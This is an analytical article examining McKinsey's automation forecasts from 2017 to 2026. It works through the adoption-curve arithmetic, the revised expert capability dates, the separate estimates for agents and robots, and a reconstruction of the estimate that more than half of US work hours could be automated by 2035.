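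But downloading a program quickly doesn't speed up the rest of automation. The McKinsey Global Institute itself lists slow adoption among the reasons its projections might be too high, because companies have to invest heavily and redesign their processes, and they had been slow to adopt even older digital technologies. A bank can take an afternoon to buy a program that reads loan applications, but it may then spend years connecting the program to its records, satisfying regulators and deciding who is responsible for a wrong answer.

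Calibration data of this kind also measure adoption differently from the model. An adoption curve for cell phones or airbags counts how many people or cars have one, while automation adoption is a share of work hours. If 80 percent of employers use a program, but each uses it for only a tenth of the hours it could automate, adoption is 80 percent by the first measure and 8 percent by the second. The difference hardly matters for airbags, since a car with an airbag has the full benefit, but it can be very large for general-purpose software. It probably makes the fast curve too fast for work hours, even where that curve is right for subscriptions.

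The choice of technologies introduces another bias, because all of them caught on. Products that stalled after a promising start never reached 90 percent adoption, so they can't be used to measure how many years that takes. The Bass formula has the same limitation, because F always approaches 100 percent of the eventual adopters, and someone has to decide in advance how many of those there will be. If customers go on preferring a human teacher, or a law requires a human signature, adoption may level off well below the technical maximum. McKinsey recognized that regulation and social acceptance matter, but a model that represents them as delay assumes that all resistance eventually ends.

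None of this is evidence against the S shape itself. According to Communications of the ACM, adoption follows an S-curve for almost all technologies, even when the process looks disorderly to the managers involved. It is harder to predict how quickly the majority will follow the early adopters. Innovation Research Caucus' *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption* (2025), a review of past technologies for the British innovation agency Innovate UK, looks beyond early adopters because the benefits of digital technology and AI are likely to depend on use across businesses and society. In the Bass model, the majority's behavior depends almost entirely on q, which is very hard to estimate from the first few years of sales.

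### Is the midpoint a forecast?

In December 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute wrote, "The intent of this research is not to forecast", and described its results as an incomplete set of scenarios to guide preparation. It called the earliest and latest scenarios the extremes of the range it had modeled, but attached no probabilities to them. The range is therefore not a confidence interval, and nothing in the model makes the midpoint more likely than a figure nearer either end.

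The earliest and latest scenarios are far apart partly because one makes favorable assumptions at every stage and the other makes unfavorable ones. If each of the four stages had a one-in-five chance of going as fast as the earliest scenario assumes, and the stages were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 625. The true chance would be higher because the stages are linked, since a big advance in AI could shorten development and cut costs as well as improve capabilities, but the model doesn't show how much higher.

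Averaging two extreme results also gives a different answer from using middling assumptions. The fast and slow curves in the earlier table reach 90 percent and 17 percent after eight years, for an average of about 53 percent. A curve halfway between them in speed (p = 0.012, q = 0.29) takes 18 years to reach 90 percent and is at only about 29 percent after eight years. After 20 years, the average is 84 percent, which is lower than the middle curve's 94 percent. A midpoint line therefore tends to show automation starting earlier and finishing later than it would if everything went at a medium pace.

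Even so, the December report relied mainly on the midpoint and gave the slow half of the range much less attention than the fast half. It estimated that by 2030 machines might take over work equivalent to 10 million full-time jobs worldwide in the latest scenario, 400 million at the midpoint and 800 million in the earliest. The report's best-known range, the 75 million to 375 million people who might have to change occupational category, runs from the midpoint to the earliest scenario. In the latest scenario, fewer than 10 million people would have to change. The McKinsey Global Institute said it left this "edge-case scenario" out of its exhibits because the effect on the workforce was so small, although the earliest scenario, which supplied the 375 million figure, was just as much an edge case.

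## 2023 and 2024: generative AI brings the dates forward

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had about 100 million users. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images or computer code and uses them to produce new material. It handled language well enough that McKinsey's 2017 estimates of when machines would reach certain capabilities looked too late, and McKinsey revised them in three reports between June 2023 and May 2024. McKinsey has since replaced the figures in those reports, but the last of them already included a projection for 2035 close to the 2026 headline figure.

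In an interview on McKinsey's website, Michael Chui said that the team had used the method established in 2017. The model still scored each work activity separately and took it through the same four stages. The main change was in the first stage, which estimates when machines will reach human levels of performance.

### New dates for the capabilities

McKinsey's June 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, compares two sets of expert estimates of when machines would match the median person and the top quartile. One set dates from 2017, and the other takes generative AI into account. For language understanding, the earliest year for median performance moved from 2027 to 2023, so the experts now thought machines had already reached it.

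A later McKinsey explainer describes the chart of these results in words, with one approximate date per capability for each round:

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Emotionally appropriate output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
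| Reasoning about emotion | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Coordinating with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Sensing emotion | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |
| Generating natural language; articulating output; sensory perception | – | – | no change |

The table is a better guide to which capabilities moved than to how far. The date for language understanding moves by 30 years in the table but by only four in the report's text, probably because the text gives the earliest year for median performance, while the explainer reduces each range of years in the chart to a single date. Other publications took different dates from the same research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Want More Clarity on Generative AI?* has creativity moving from 2030–2045 to 2025–2030, a shift of five years for the earliest date and 15 for the latest. Deseret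 News, a Utah newspaper, looked at top-quartile performance and reported shifts of 20 to 25 years for creativity, language and some of the emotional capabilities.

The chart covers 11 of the 18 capabilities and leaves out all four physical ones. This fits McKinsey's finding that generative AI did much less to advance the automation of physical work, since developers had built it for cognitive tasks.

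Even the smallest of these shifts can greatly change a projection for 2030. Suppose that language understanding is the only capability machines lack for some activity, that developers need two years to turn it into a product, and that the product costs less than the wage as soon as it goes on sale. Adoption then starts in 2029 if machines reach the required level in 2027, and in 2025 if they reach it in 2023. The next table applies the fast and slow adoption curves used earlier to illustrate the 2017 model.

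| Share of the activity automated | Adoption starts in 2029 | Adoption starts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, fast curve | 3% | 50% |
| By 2030, slow curve | 1% | 8% |
| By 2035, fast curve | 67% | 97% |
| By 2035, slow curve | 11% | 24% |

Moving the date four years earlier adds 47 percentage points in 2030 on the fast curve but only 7 on the slow one. The effect of the new dates depends heavily on how quickly employers adopt the technology, which the experts did not address when they revised the dates.

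### From half of working time to 60 or 70 percent

With the new ratings, McKinsey raised its worldwide estimate of technical automation potential from about 50 percent of employees' time to between 60 and 70 percent. For the United States, the McKinsey Global Institute's estimate rose from 44 to 62 percent.

Most of this increase was already implicit in the model. In 2015, Chui and colleagues found that raising machines' language understanding to the median human level would alone add 13 percentage points to the US total. The experts changed their rating of that ability in 2023.

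McKinsey estimated that about 40 percent of work activities require at least median language understanding. The estimated share of work that could be automated rose by much less than that because many of these activities also require other abilities that machines lacked. For example, a nurse explaining a treatment to a frightened patient has to notice the patient's fear as well as understand their questions.

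The 60 to 70 percent figure covers generative AI and all other technologies, including robots and ordinary software. In his interview, Chui spoke of the share of working time with the theoretical potential "to be transformed", which sounds weaker than the report's word, "automate". In November 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute replaced the US figure with its estimate of about 57 percent.

The adoption model also gave earlier dates. McKinsey now expected machines to be doing half of the world's 2023 work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. It gave its previous range, for the activities of 2016, as 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. Those dates were slightly earlier than the ones in the 2017 report, which had a midpoint of 2055. McKinsey described the change as an acceleration of "roughly a decade". The new midpoint is eight years earlier than 2053 and ten years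 earlier than 2055.

### The 2030 projection, with and without generative AI

In July 2023, the McKinsey Global Institute applied the revised model to the United States in *Generative AI and the future of work in America*. It projected that automation could take over 29.5 percent of current work hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI.

To isolate the difference, the institute modeled each adoption scenario both with and without the acceleration from generative AI. The published results include the range with generative AI and the gap between the two versions in each scenario, so subtraction gives the rest:

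| Scenario for 2030 | Without generative AI | With generative AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 40% | 55.3% | 15 points |
| Late | about 3% | 3.7% | 1 point |
| Midpoint | 21.5% | 29.5% | 8 points |

The eight-point difference is the average of two scenarios. Generative AI automates an extra 15 percent of the country's work hours by 2030 if employers adopt it quickly, but makes almost no difference by then if they adopt it slowly. The institute gave the range of 3.7 to 55.3 percent in a footnote and called it "very wide", but 30 percent was the figure widely quoted.

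The version without generative AI is close to the institute's December 2017 projection, in which the midpoint for 2030 was 23 percent and the earliest scenario 44 percent. The two projections start from different years, so they are not exactly comparable, but the upward revision came from the new assumptions about generative AI.

Some press coverage attributed the whole estimate to generative AI. Fortune (2023) reported that people who stay in their current jobs would see generative AI automate "30% of their work hours". But nearly three-quarters of the 29.5 percent was automation the institute expected without generative AI, from technologies such as industrial robots and document-processing systems. Fortune also applied a national average to every worker and presented what could happen as what would happen. The averages varied widely between kinds of work, and generative AI made the largest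 difference for lawyers and judges, whose automated share rose by 22 percentage points.

The institute also argued that generative AI would spread quickly because the tools are cheap and easy to obtain and integrate. In the model, a low price lets a product pass the wage test sooner, and easy integration shortens the development stage. Neither changes the S-curve that adoption follows afterward.

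### Forty-eight percent by 2035

Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues (2024), in *A new future of work*, compared the United States with nine European Union members and the United Kingdom. They kept the projection that automation could absorb 30 percent of US work hours by 2030 and estimated 27 percent for Europe. They then extended the adoption model by five years and found that the midpoint could rise to 48 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Europe by 2035.

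The 2026 headline of "more than half" was therefore modestly higher than a figure McKinsey had already published. If the headline total is about 55 percent, as the arithmetic from the later studies suggests, the estimate for 2035 rose by about seven points in a little over two years. The baseline also changed, because each report is based on the hours people were working around the time it came out.

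Few people noticed the 48 percent estimate for 2035 in 2024. Hazan and colleagues gave it one sentence in a report about 2030. For 2035 they modeled only automation adoption, not the number of workers who would have to change occupations, so the estimate made a poor headline.

In their technical appendix, Hazan and colleagues describe the adoption curve as a Bass model, the same formula McKinsey used in 2017. Half of eventual adopters have the technology after about five years in the earliest scenario and about 16 in the latest, which fits the 2017 calibration. So McKinsey changed its view of what machines could do but still assumed that employers would adopt them at the historical pace.

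The early and late scenarios are still the two extremes of the model. Hazan and colleagues construct two more scenarios for Europe by averaging them:

- faster = (early + late) ÷ 2, which is the usual midpoint;
- slower = (late + faster) ÷ 2, which is one-quarter early and three-quarters late.

For 2030, McKinsey estimates that automation could absorb 2 percent of European work hours in the late scenario and 27 percent in the faster one. These figures imply about 14 or 15 percent in the slower scenario and about 52 percent in the early one. The name "faster" is confusing because that scenario lies halfway between the extremes.

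Hazan and colleagues added the slower scenario because the midpoint would require Europeans to change occupations about twice as often as they did before the pandemic, which seemed a lot to expect. It isn't based on a separate assessment of the technology or of European companies. Americans already changed occupations more often, so they gave only the midpoint for the United States. Under the same averaging rule, a slower American scenario for 2030 would be about 17 percent of work hours instead of 30. Including it would have given readers a very different impression of how certain the US figure was.

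The 48 percent for 2035 is also an average of two extreme scenarios, one early and one late, so their percentages must add up to 96. If the late scenario were at 10 percent, for example, the early one would be at 86 percent.

The European figure is less reliable than the American one, partly because the model still used O*NET's descriptions of American work. For the Czech Republic, Italy and Poland, it also had to estimate how many people work in each occupation from the pattern in other European countries.

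Hazan and colleagues say adoption could slow in both regions if companies struggle to find good uses for AI or people who know how to apply it, if shortages of computing power or electricity make it more expensive, or if customers insist on talking to a person. The researchers say they have not explicitly modeled some social, political and regulatory developments.

### Expert opinion and workplace evidence

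The McKinsey Global Institute says it based its range of technical capabilities on "interviews with experts and survey responses". The 2023 revision therefore relied mostly on what specialists thought machines could do or would soon be able to do. The adoption curve has an empirical basis, but it was not new in 2023.

The experts' new date for language understanding, 2023, partly described existing products. By the middle of that year, anyone could ask a chatbot to summarize a contract or answer a complaint and judge the result. The experts' dates for coordination and for reasoning about emotion were still predictions, because they were a decade or more away.

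In 2017, the experts' earliest date for language understanding, the capability that mattered most to the total, was four years later than the date McKinsey now accepted, so even the early scenario built on it was too late. Yet the gap between the early and late scenarios narrowed in 2023, and McKinsey took this as a sign of greater confidence about when the capabilities would arrive. The experts had more evidence than in 2017 because they had seen the technology work, but it had also just surprised them, which would have been a good reason to keep the range wide.

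McKinsey had some workplace evidence from a trial in which 40 of its own software developers used generative AI tools. According to the McKinsey explainer, they spent 45 to 50 percent less time documenting code and 35 to 45 percent less time writing it. On highly complex tasks, they saved less than 10 percent. These measurements are useful, but they come from a small group at one firm, in an occupation where the tools were unusually strong. They also don't translate directly into the model, because its all-or-nothing scoring rule can't represent a developer who still writes code but takes 40 percent less time.

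For the 2024 report, Hazan and colleagues surveyed 1,128 senior executives in five countries about the skills their companies needed and how they planned to obtain them. They also mention a financial institution that analyzed its employees' activities and concluded that AI could save about half of their working hours. This is also an estimate of potential, made by the company itself, and Hazan and colleagues note that the company's adoption strategy would temper it.

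Surveys of actual use couldn't yet show whether the early or the late scenario was right, because the fast and slow adoption curves hardly differ in their first two years. In one survey that McKinsey cited in 2023, about 60 percent of sales and marketing leaders said their organizations rarely or never used generative AI, a low level of use that fits both scenarios at that stage.

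## November 2025 to May 2026: agents and robots are counted separately

On 25 November 2025, ten months before the 2035 estimate, Yee and colleagues published a new figure for technical automation potential in the United States. They estimated that machines could in theory perform about 57 percent of current work hours, with agents doing 44 percent and robots 13 percent. McKinsey's earlier headline totals had combined software and machinery. Separating them is useful because employers are likely to adopt agents and robots at different speeds. Physical machines usually cost more and take longer to reach workplaces, as the 2017 adoption model assumed.

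### Physical and nonphysical hours

McKinsey sorts each work activity by the capabilities a person needs to do it. Every activity takes some thought, but one that also calls for fine motor skills, gross motor skills or mobility is physical, and only a robot can automate it. McKinsey classes all other activities as nonphysical and assigns them to agents. It grouped navigation with the physical capabilities in 2017 but now counts it as cognitive.

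McKinsey then compares what machines can do with the level of human proficiency that the activity requires, much as it did in 2017. The two steps together divide the country's work hours into four parts:

| Share of all US work hours | Machines could do it | People still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical work | 44% (agents) | 21% | 65% |
| Physical work | 13% (robots) | 22% | 35% |
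| Total | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Agents could do about 68 percent of the nonphysical hours (44 ÷ 65), while robots could do about 37 percent of the physical ones (13 ÷ 35). Robots therefore have a smaller share of all hours both because there is less physical work and because they can do a smaller part of it. If robots could also do 68 percent of the physical hours, they would cover about 24 percent of all hours instead of 13.

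The sorting rule assigns a whole activity to robots even when the hard part is mental. Driving a truck takes hands and feet, so the hours count as physical, and Yee and colleagues name drivers among the workers whom robots could largely replace in theory. The difficulty is in writing software that can interpret a busy road, since engineers have long known how to make a motor turn a steering wheel. Better software could raise the robots' share considerably without advances in mechanical hands or legs.

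A second quirk is that activities are rated by how people do them now. A toll collector needs dexterity to hand over change, but an electronic toll tag does the same job without it. When a machine can avoid using a difficult ability, the rating overstates what the machine needs, and the estimate of automation potential comes out too low.

### What stays with people, and why

Of the 21 percent of hours that are nonphysical and out of reach, about 15 percentage points need social or emotional capabilities. Yee and colleagues give the examples of a teacher who reads a student's expression and a salesperson who senses that a client is losing interest, both of whom have to respond in the moment. Agents could already do other work that draws on these capabilities, about 8 percent of all hours. This is presumably work where a modest level is enough, such as replying politely to a routine complaint.

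The main obstacles to automating more physical work are the fine motor skills, dexterity and awareness of surroundings it requires. Robots would have to grasp delicate objects or handle surgical instruments reliably before many of the remaining 22 points could be automated.

Yee and colleagues also mention oversight, quality control and the fact that customers, students and patients often prefer a human being. This preference isn't one of the 18 capabilities, so it can't by itself move an hour from the 57 percent to the 43 percent. It does affect adoption, for example when a patient insists on hearing a diagnosis from a doctor, however well a machine could deliver it. Some of the hours that McKinsey counts as automatable may therefore stay with people.

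A robot can count toward technical potential even if its price and battery life limit its use. Advanced humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in spaces built for people, cost between $150,000 and $500,000 each in the United States in 2025. Yee and colleagues thought the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use. Most humanoids could also run for only two to four hours on a charge.

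### Seven groups of occupations

Yee and colleagues also sorted about 800 occupations into seven groups by how much of each occupation's time people, agents and robots could cover. The percentages in the next table are shares of the workforce, not of hours.

| Group | Share of US workers | Average pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centric | 34% | $71,000 | registered nurses, psychologists, firefighters |
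| People–agent | 21% | $74,000 | sales representatives, secondary school teachers |
| People–robot | under 1% | $54,000 | insulation workers, drywall installers |
| People–agent–robot | 5% | $60,000 | receptionists, medical assistants |
| Agent-centric | 30% | $70,000 | accountants, software developers, lawyers |
| Robot-centric | 8% | $42,000 | stockers, welders, cooks |
| Agent–robot | 2% | $49,000 | machine setters, bakers, library assistants |

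Machines could do most of the work in the last three groups, which employ about 40 percent of workers. The three groups that combine people with machines employ about 27 percent, although Yee and colleagues round this up to "about one-third" in their text.

About half the hours in the "people-centric" group go to physical activity that machines can't yet do. The group includes many jobs in building and maintenance as well as in healthcare, so the label covers more than work that depends on empathy.

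Accountants, developers and lawyers belong to a group of occupations in which agents could do most of the work. Average pay in that group is within $1,000 of the average for people-centric occupations. Among the most exposed workers, the low-paid ones are those whose tasks a robot could do, and the wage test in McKinsey's adoption model delays automation for them.

Each group label applies to a whole occupation, so the labels have some of the same trouble with cutoffs as Frey and Osborne's estimate. McKinsey classified welders as robot-centric in its American report but put them in the agent–robot group in its later European study. The change may reflect a small difference in scores near a boundary. It doesn't affect the 57 percent, which McKinsey gets by adding up hours, but it is a good reason not to read much into any single occupation's group.

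Yee and colleagues expect that some of the work in "agent-centric" jobs may become fully automated, but that people will still have to guide, supervise and verify it. They also describe the whole grouping as showing what is technically possible with the present mix of tasks. The "agent-centric" label therefore does not mean that 30 percent of jobs will disappear. Lichtenberg (2025) likewise explained, in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, that the 57 percent measures technical potential in tasks. The headline above the article was less precise, describing AI as "already" able to automate 57 percent of work hours and omitting the words "in theory".

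### Why 57 percent is lower than 60 to 70 percent

In 2023, McKinsey estimated that 60 to 70 percent of working time worldwide, and 62 percent in the United States, could technically be automated. AI improved a great deal over the next two years, yet the US estimate fell to 57 percent, which, taken at face value, would mean that machines had become less capable.

According to the chart notes, the 57 percent figure is from the late scenario of expert estimates, and the early scenario for the United States is 65 percent. In an endnote, Yee and colleagues add that agents and robots could perform 60 to 70 percent of the world's work hours in the early scenario, the same range that McKinsey published in 2023.

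Even an estimate of existing technology has an early and a late version, because experts disagree about what machines can already do. If the early and late dates for a capability are 2023 and 2027, then in an estimate for 2024, machines have that capability in the early scenario but not in the late one.

In the notation used for the 2017 model, the rating M(k) of machines on capability *k* now has two values, and the early one is at least as high as the late one for every capability. Running the same sum over all work hours with each set of ratings gives

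P(early) = 65 percent and P(late) = 57 percent.

The eight-point difference is the share of US work hours that machines can do today according to the optimistic ratings but not the cautious ones. It gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on judgment, but it doesn't capture any error that both groups of experts share.

Whether automation potential rose or fell between 2023 and 2025 depends on which scenario produced the old figure of 62 percent. The matching global ranges suggest that it came from the early scenario. If so, the like-for-like change in the United States is a rise from 62 to 65 percent. If it was instead a midpoint, it should be compared with 61 percent, the average of 57 and 65, and potential barely changed. In either case, most or all of the apparent drop from 62 to 57 percent comes from McKinsey's choice to put the cautious end of the range in the headline.

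This choice also complicates comparisons with adoption, because McKinsey's main adoption figures come from a midpoint or base scenario, while the 57 percent comes from the late one. Comparing the 57 percent with "more than half" of hours by 2035 makes it look as if employers will by then have automated nearly all the work that the machines of the mid-2020s could do. On the early ratings, about ten percentage points would still be left to automate.

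### The same method in Europe

In May 2026, Sylvain Johansson and four McKinsey colleagues published the European edition, which covers ten countries with more than three-quarters of the region's labor force and economic output. They estimated that machines could perform 58 percent of work hours there, with agents doing 44 percent and robots 14 percent. Like the American headline figure, this one is for the late scenario, so the two are comparable. The reports differ only in the early scenario, for which Johansson and colleagues give the global range of 60 to 70 percent, while the American report gives a national figure.

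Johansson and colleagues again used O*NET's descriptions of American work, so the closeness of the two totals is not independent support for either. The comparison mostly reflects differences in the mix of occupations. People-centric jobs make up 31 percent of employment in the ten countries, against 34 percent in the United States, which helps explain Europe's slightly higher automation potential. The mix also explains why that potential ranges from 54 to 64 percent across the individual European countries.

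### How old is "today's technology"?

Yee and colleagues kept McKinsey's generous definition of demonstrated technology, which includes abilities that researchers have shown only in a laboratory. Estimates based on this definition need frequent updating, and the 57 percent was already slightly out of date when published. The report's text refers to today's technology, but its charts give the potential for 2024. The European edition also used 2024, although it appeared in May 2026. When McKinsey published its 2035 estimate, the 57 percent was the best-known figure for what existing machines could do, but it described technology about two years old.

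AI systems have since become much better at reasoning through hard problems and at carrying out long tasks on a computer. Better reasoning may add less to the total than one would expect, because McKinsey's experts had already estimated that machines reached human-level reasoning around 2023. Further progress therefore changes the score only for activities that need a higher level. And only about 6 of the 21 points of nonphysical work left to people need no social or emotional capability. A machine that reasons very well but can't tell that a client is upset would probably still fail at the other 15.

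Long tasks could make a bigger difference, because they often involve coordination with other people and machines. In 2023, the experts didn't expect machines to match people at coordinating with multiple agents until about 2035. By November 2025, according to Yee and colleagues, AI agents were beginning to deal with a customer, process the transaction and arrange the follow-up, and developers had released protocols that let teams of agents communicate. This doesn't prove that machines coordinate as well as the median person, but it suggests that 2035 was too late. Under McKinsey's scoring rule, an earlier date would make a whole block of work hours count as automatable at once.

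The physical ratings are less likely to have gone out of date so quickly, since robots still lack the dexterity that most manual work requires. But more hours depend on these ratings. The 22 points of physical work now left to people exceed the late scenario's entire total for robots.

### From potential to use by 2030

Yee and colleagues also used the adoption model to estimate that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in economic value in the United States by 2030 in the midpoint scenario. They measured this value by the wages now paid for the automated hours. In that scenario, machines would perform about 27 percent of current work hours by 2030, slightly less than the 29.5 percent that McKinsey projected in 2023, despite two more years of rapid progress in AI.

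For Europe, Johansson and colleagues published a slower scenario alongside the midpoint, as Hazan and colleagues had done in 2024. In the slower scenario, automation is worth $1.1 trillion in 2030 instead of $1.9 trillion. The American report has no slower scenario for its $2.9 trillion estimate, although Yee and colleagues recognize that employers can be slow to adopt technology. They point out that only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud in 2023, even though the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

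## September 2026: how the 2035 figure was calculated

In November 2025, McKinsey's midpoint estimate was that automation could absorb about 27 percent of current work hours by 2030. Ten months later, it estimated that the share could be more than half by 2035, or about 55 percent judging by the follow-up study. If both figures are right, automation will absorb about as many hours between 2030 and 2035 as in all the years before.

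Ramírez and colleagues give the results of their base estimate in the report's summary and refer readers to a technical appendix for the details. The calculation here is a reconstruction that follows the method McKinsey described in 2024 and 2025 and assumes values where McKinsey published none alongside the headline figure.

McKinsey probably used the same method as in its November 2025 report. Ramírez and Castresana worked on both reports, and the two glossaries define automation adoption in almost the same words.

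### The starting values

Yee and colleagues used employment and pay data for 2024. The September report's projection runs about a decade, to 2035, so its base year is probably 2024 or 2025. The choice between them makes little difference to a national percentage, because the mix of occupations changes slowly. The hours include full-time and part-time paid work but not unpaid activities such as housework.

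The latest published estimate of technical automation potential is also for 2024, at 57 percent of work hours in the late scenario and 65 percent in the early one.

The appendix that Hazan and colleagues published in 2024 is the best guide to the adoption curve. At the speeds it gives, adoption must start by 2030 in the earliest scenario, and by 2019 in the latest, for an activity to be half automated by 2035.

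Yee and colleagues say that wages, implementation expenses, development time and policy influence adoption, but their main text gives no values for them, so costs are harder to reconstruct. They also note that only about 10 percent of US occupations require a skill mandated by law, and they expect faster adoption in the rest.

Their estimate of economic value gives a hint about the wage test. The $2.9 trillion for 2030 is the pay for the automated hours, and dividing it by 27 percent gives

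$2.9 trillion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $10.7 trillion,

which is close to the total pay of about 155 million US employees at an average of $68,000. The automated hours therefore pay about the national average. If the wage test were keeping many low-paid hours out of the total, the automated hours would probably pay more than that. This suggests that the test has little overall effect by 2030, perhaps because most of the automation is cheap software. But the evidence is weak, since well-paid legal work and low-paid clerical work could also balance out.

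### If machines stopped improving

If technical potential stayed at its 2024 level, employers would have to use 96 percent of the late scenario's potential (55 ÷ 57) for adoption to reach 55 percent of hours by 2035. Even 50 percent adoption would require using 88 percent of it. With the more optimistic early ratings, the shares would be 85 and 77 percent.

That would be very fast by historical standards. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread and industrial robots took decades. Among the 25 technologies McKinsey used for calibration in 2017, only the fastest reached 90 percent adoption within ten years.

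If adoption started in 2025 for all these hours, employers would be using 97 percent of the potential by 2035 on the fast curve used earlier to illustrate the 2017 model, and 24 percent on the slow one. That is about 63 percent of all hours in the early scenario and 14 percent in the late one, with a midpoint of 38 percent.

An earlier start to adoption, in 2015, would raise the 2035 midpoint to 52 percent without any improvement in the machines. But it would also put the 2030 midpoint at about 46 percent, far above the 27 percent that McKinsey published for that year. So with potential fixed at its 2024 level, these curves can't match both the 2030 and 2035 figures.

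### If the potential rises

The other possibility is that machines become able to do much more of today's work. How much more depends on how fully employers use them:

| Share of the 2035 potential in use | Potential needed for 50% adoption | Potential needed for 55% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 61% |
| 80% | 63% | 69% |
| 70% | 71% | 79% |
| 60% | 83% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | impossible |

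If 70 percent of the automation potential were used, for example, that potential would have to rise from 57 to 79 percent of work hours for adoption to reach 55 percent. The 22-point increase equals all the physical work that Yee and colleagues left to people.

The timing of the increase matters as much as its size. About 15 percent of hours are nonphysical work that still needs people's social and emotional capabilities. By the dates experts gave in 2023, machines won't have all three of these capabilities until about 2033, so adoption can't start before then for activities that need them all. Even on the fast adoption curve, only about 8 percent of such work would be automated two years later, so the full 15 percent would add about one percentage point to the automated share of hours by 2035.

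Most of the extra potential therefore has to arrive before about 2030. It could come from better coordination between AI agents, reasoning good enough for expert work, or more dexterous robots. McKinsey may also have brought forward its dates for the emotional capabilities.

Yee and colleagues argued that creating the projected value by 2030 might depend less on technological breakthroughs than on how organizations redesign workflows. This is reasonable for 2030, when 27 percent adoption would use less than half of the existing potential, but the 2035 figure depends much more on better machines.

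### A set of inputs that gives "more than half"

The next table combines existing and improved machines, using the published potential for 2024 and the same two illustrative curves. The assumptions are that employers started adopting the existing technology in 2023 and that improved machines go on sale in 2028, adding 25 percentage points of potential in the early scenario and 15 in the late one.

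| | Early scenario | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of existing technology | 65% of hours | 57% of hours |
| Share of it in use by 2035 | 99% | 32% |
| Hours automated by existing technology | 65% | 18% |
| Potential added in 2028 | 25 points | 15 points |
| Share of it in use by 2035 | 81% | 13% |
| Hours automated by the improved machines | 20% | 2% |
| Total automated by 2035 | 85% | 20% |

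The midpoint is about 53 percent. The same inputs give 31 percent for 2030, slightly above the 27 to 30 percent that McKinsey has published for that year since 2023. The headline figure is therefore consistent with McKinsey's earlier method, but other inputs could fit just as well, so this calculation doesn't show which values McKinsey used.

The total is sensitive to small changes:

- Without the improved machines, the midpoint falls to 41 percent.
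- If adoption of both the existing and the improved technology starts two years later, it falls to 45 percent.
- If a single medium-speed curve and average potentials replace the two scenarios, the result is also about 41 percent.

In this reconstruction, the last change alone determines whether the headline figure is "more than half" or "about two-fifths", even though it involves no new opinion about technology or employers.

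### The slower and faster cases

Ramírez and colleagues give a base estimate of 11 million workers who may need to change occupations, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They attribute the range to the pace of automation adoption and its effect on labor demand. Because both vary, readers can't work out a range in hours from the range in workers. A slow case might combine slow adoption with employers keeping most of the staff whose time is freed up by machines.

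The base estimate is exactly halfway between 6 and 16 million. This suggests that McKinsey again averaged a fast case and a slow one, although rounding or symmetrical assumptions could give the same result.

The range is also narrower than McKinsey's earlier ones. The fast case in the 2026 report is less than three times the slow one. In the 2023 projection of work hours for 2030, the early scenario was 15 times the late one (55.3 percent against 3.7). The difference may partly reflect comparing workers with hours, but two other explanations are likely. A later target year gives slow adopters time to catch up. In the reconstruction, the early total is about seven times the late one in 2030 but only about four times in 2035. McKinsey may also have replaced its most extreme scenarios with milder ones, like the slower scenario it added for Europe.

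McKinsey's wording has sometimes obscured its faster scenario. In 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that activities accounting for "up to 30 percent" of US hours could be automated by 2030, and Hazan and colleagues used the same phrase a year later. But 30 percent was the midpoint, not the maximum, and the early scenario in 2023 was almost twice as high.

McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age*, which summarizes the November 2025 research, says the researchers measured each skill's exposure to automation under several adoption scenarios. So McKinsey was still using more than one scenario the year before it published the 2035 estimate, though most coverage of that estimate gives a single share of hours.

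### From 2055 to 2035

McKinsey's central date for automating half of work has moved about 20 years closer since 2017:

| Estimate | Half of current work automated | Region | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | about 2055 | world | central, within a range of about 2035 to 2075 |
| June 2023 | about 2045 | world | midpoint of 2030 to 2060 |
| May 2024 | just after 2035 | United States | extended from a midpoint of 48% in 2035 |
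| September 2026 | by 2035 | United States | base estimate |

The date for 2024 is an inference. Hazan and colleagues' projected midpoint rises by 3.6 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2035. At that pace, adoption would pass 50 percent about seven months after reaching 48 percent.

The earliest date in the 2017 range, 2035, is now part of the base estimate. But the first two dates are for the world and the last two are for the United States, so this doesn't show that the most optimistic scenario has become the expected one.

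In McKinsey's December 2017 midpoint projection, machines take over 23 percent of US work hours between 2016 and 2030, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. At that pace, the United States would reach 50 percent around 2046. By this rough estimate, the change of region accounts for about nine of the 20 years, and changes in the model and its data account for the other 11 or so. The split could easily be off by several years because the estimate assumes a constant pace instead of using the adoption model.

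In 2023, McKinsey brought forward the dates by which experts expected machines to reach the required capabilities, and this change probably accounts for most of the remaining 11 years. McKinsey also updated the employment and pay data, but it kept O*NET's activities, the comparison with human performance and, at least until 2024, the adoption curve.

It is less clear why the estimate for 2035 rose from 48 percent in 2024 to about 55 percent in 2026. Higher capability ratings, a faster adoption curve, lower costs or a different way of combining the scenarios could explain the increase. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

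### What an outsider would need to repeat the calculation

McKinsey published the headline figure without several of the inputs behind it. To reproduce it, an outsider would need:

- the exact share of hours in the base estimate and in the slower and faster cases;
- the number of hours McKinsey assigns to each activity in each occupation;
- the capability levels each activity requires, and the current ratings of machines;
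- the years in which McKinsey expects machines to reach the remaining levels, in each scenario;
- the development time, initial cost and annual fall in cost for each kind of product, along with any assumed growth in wages;
- the two Bass parameters for each scenario;
- the rule for combining the scenarios into a base estimate.

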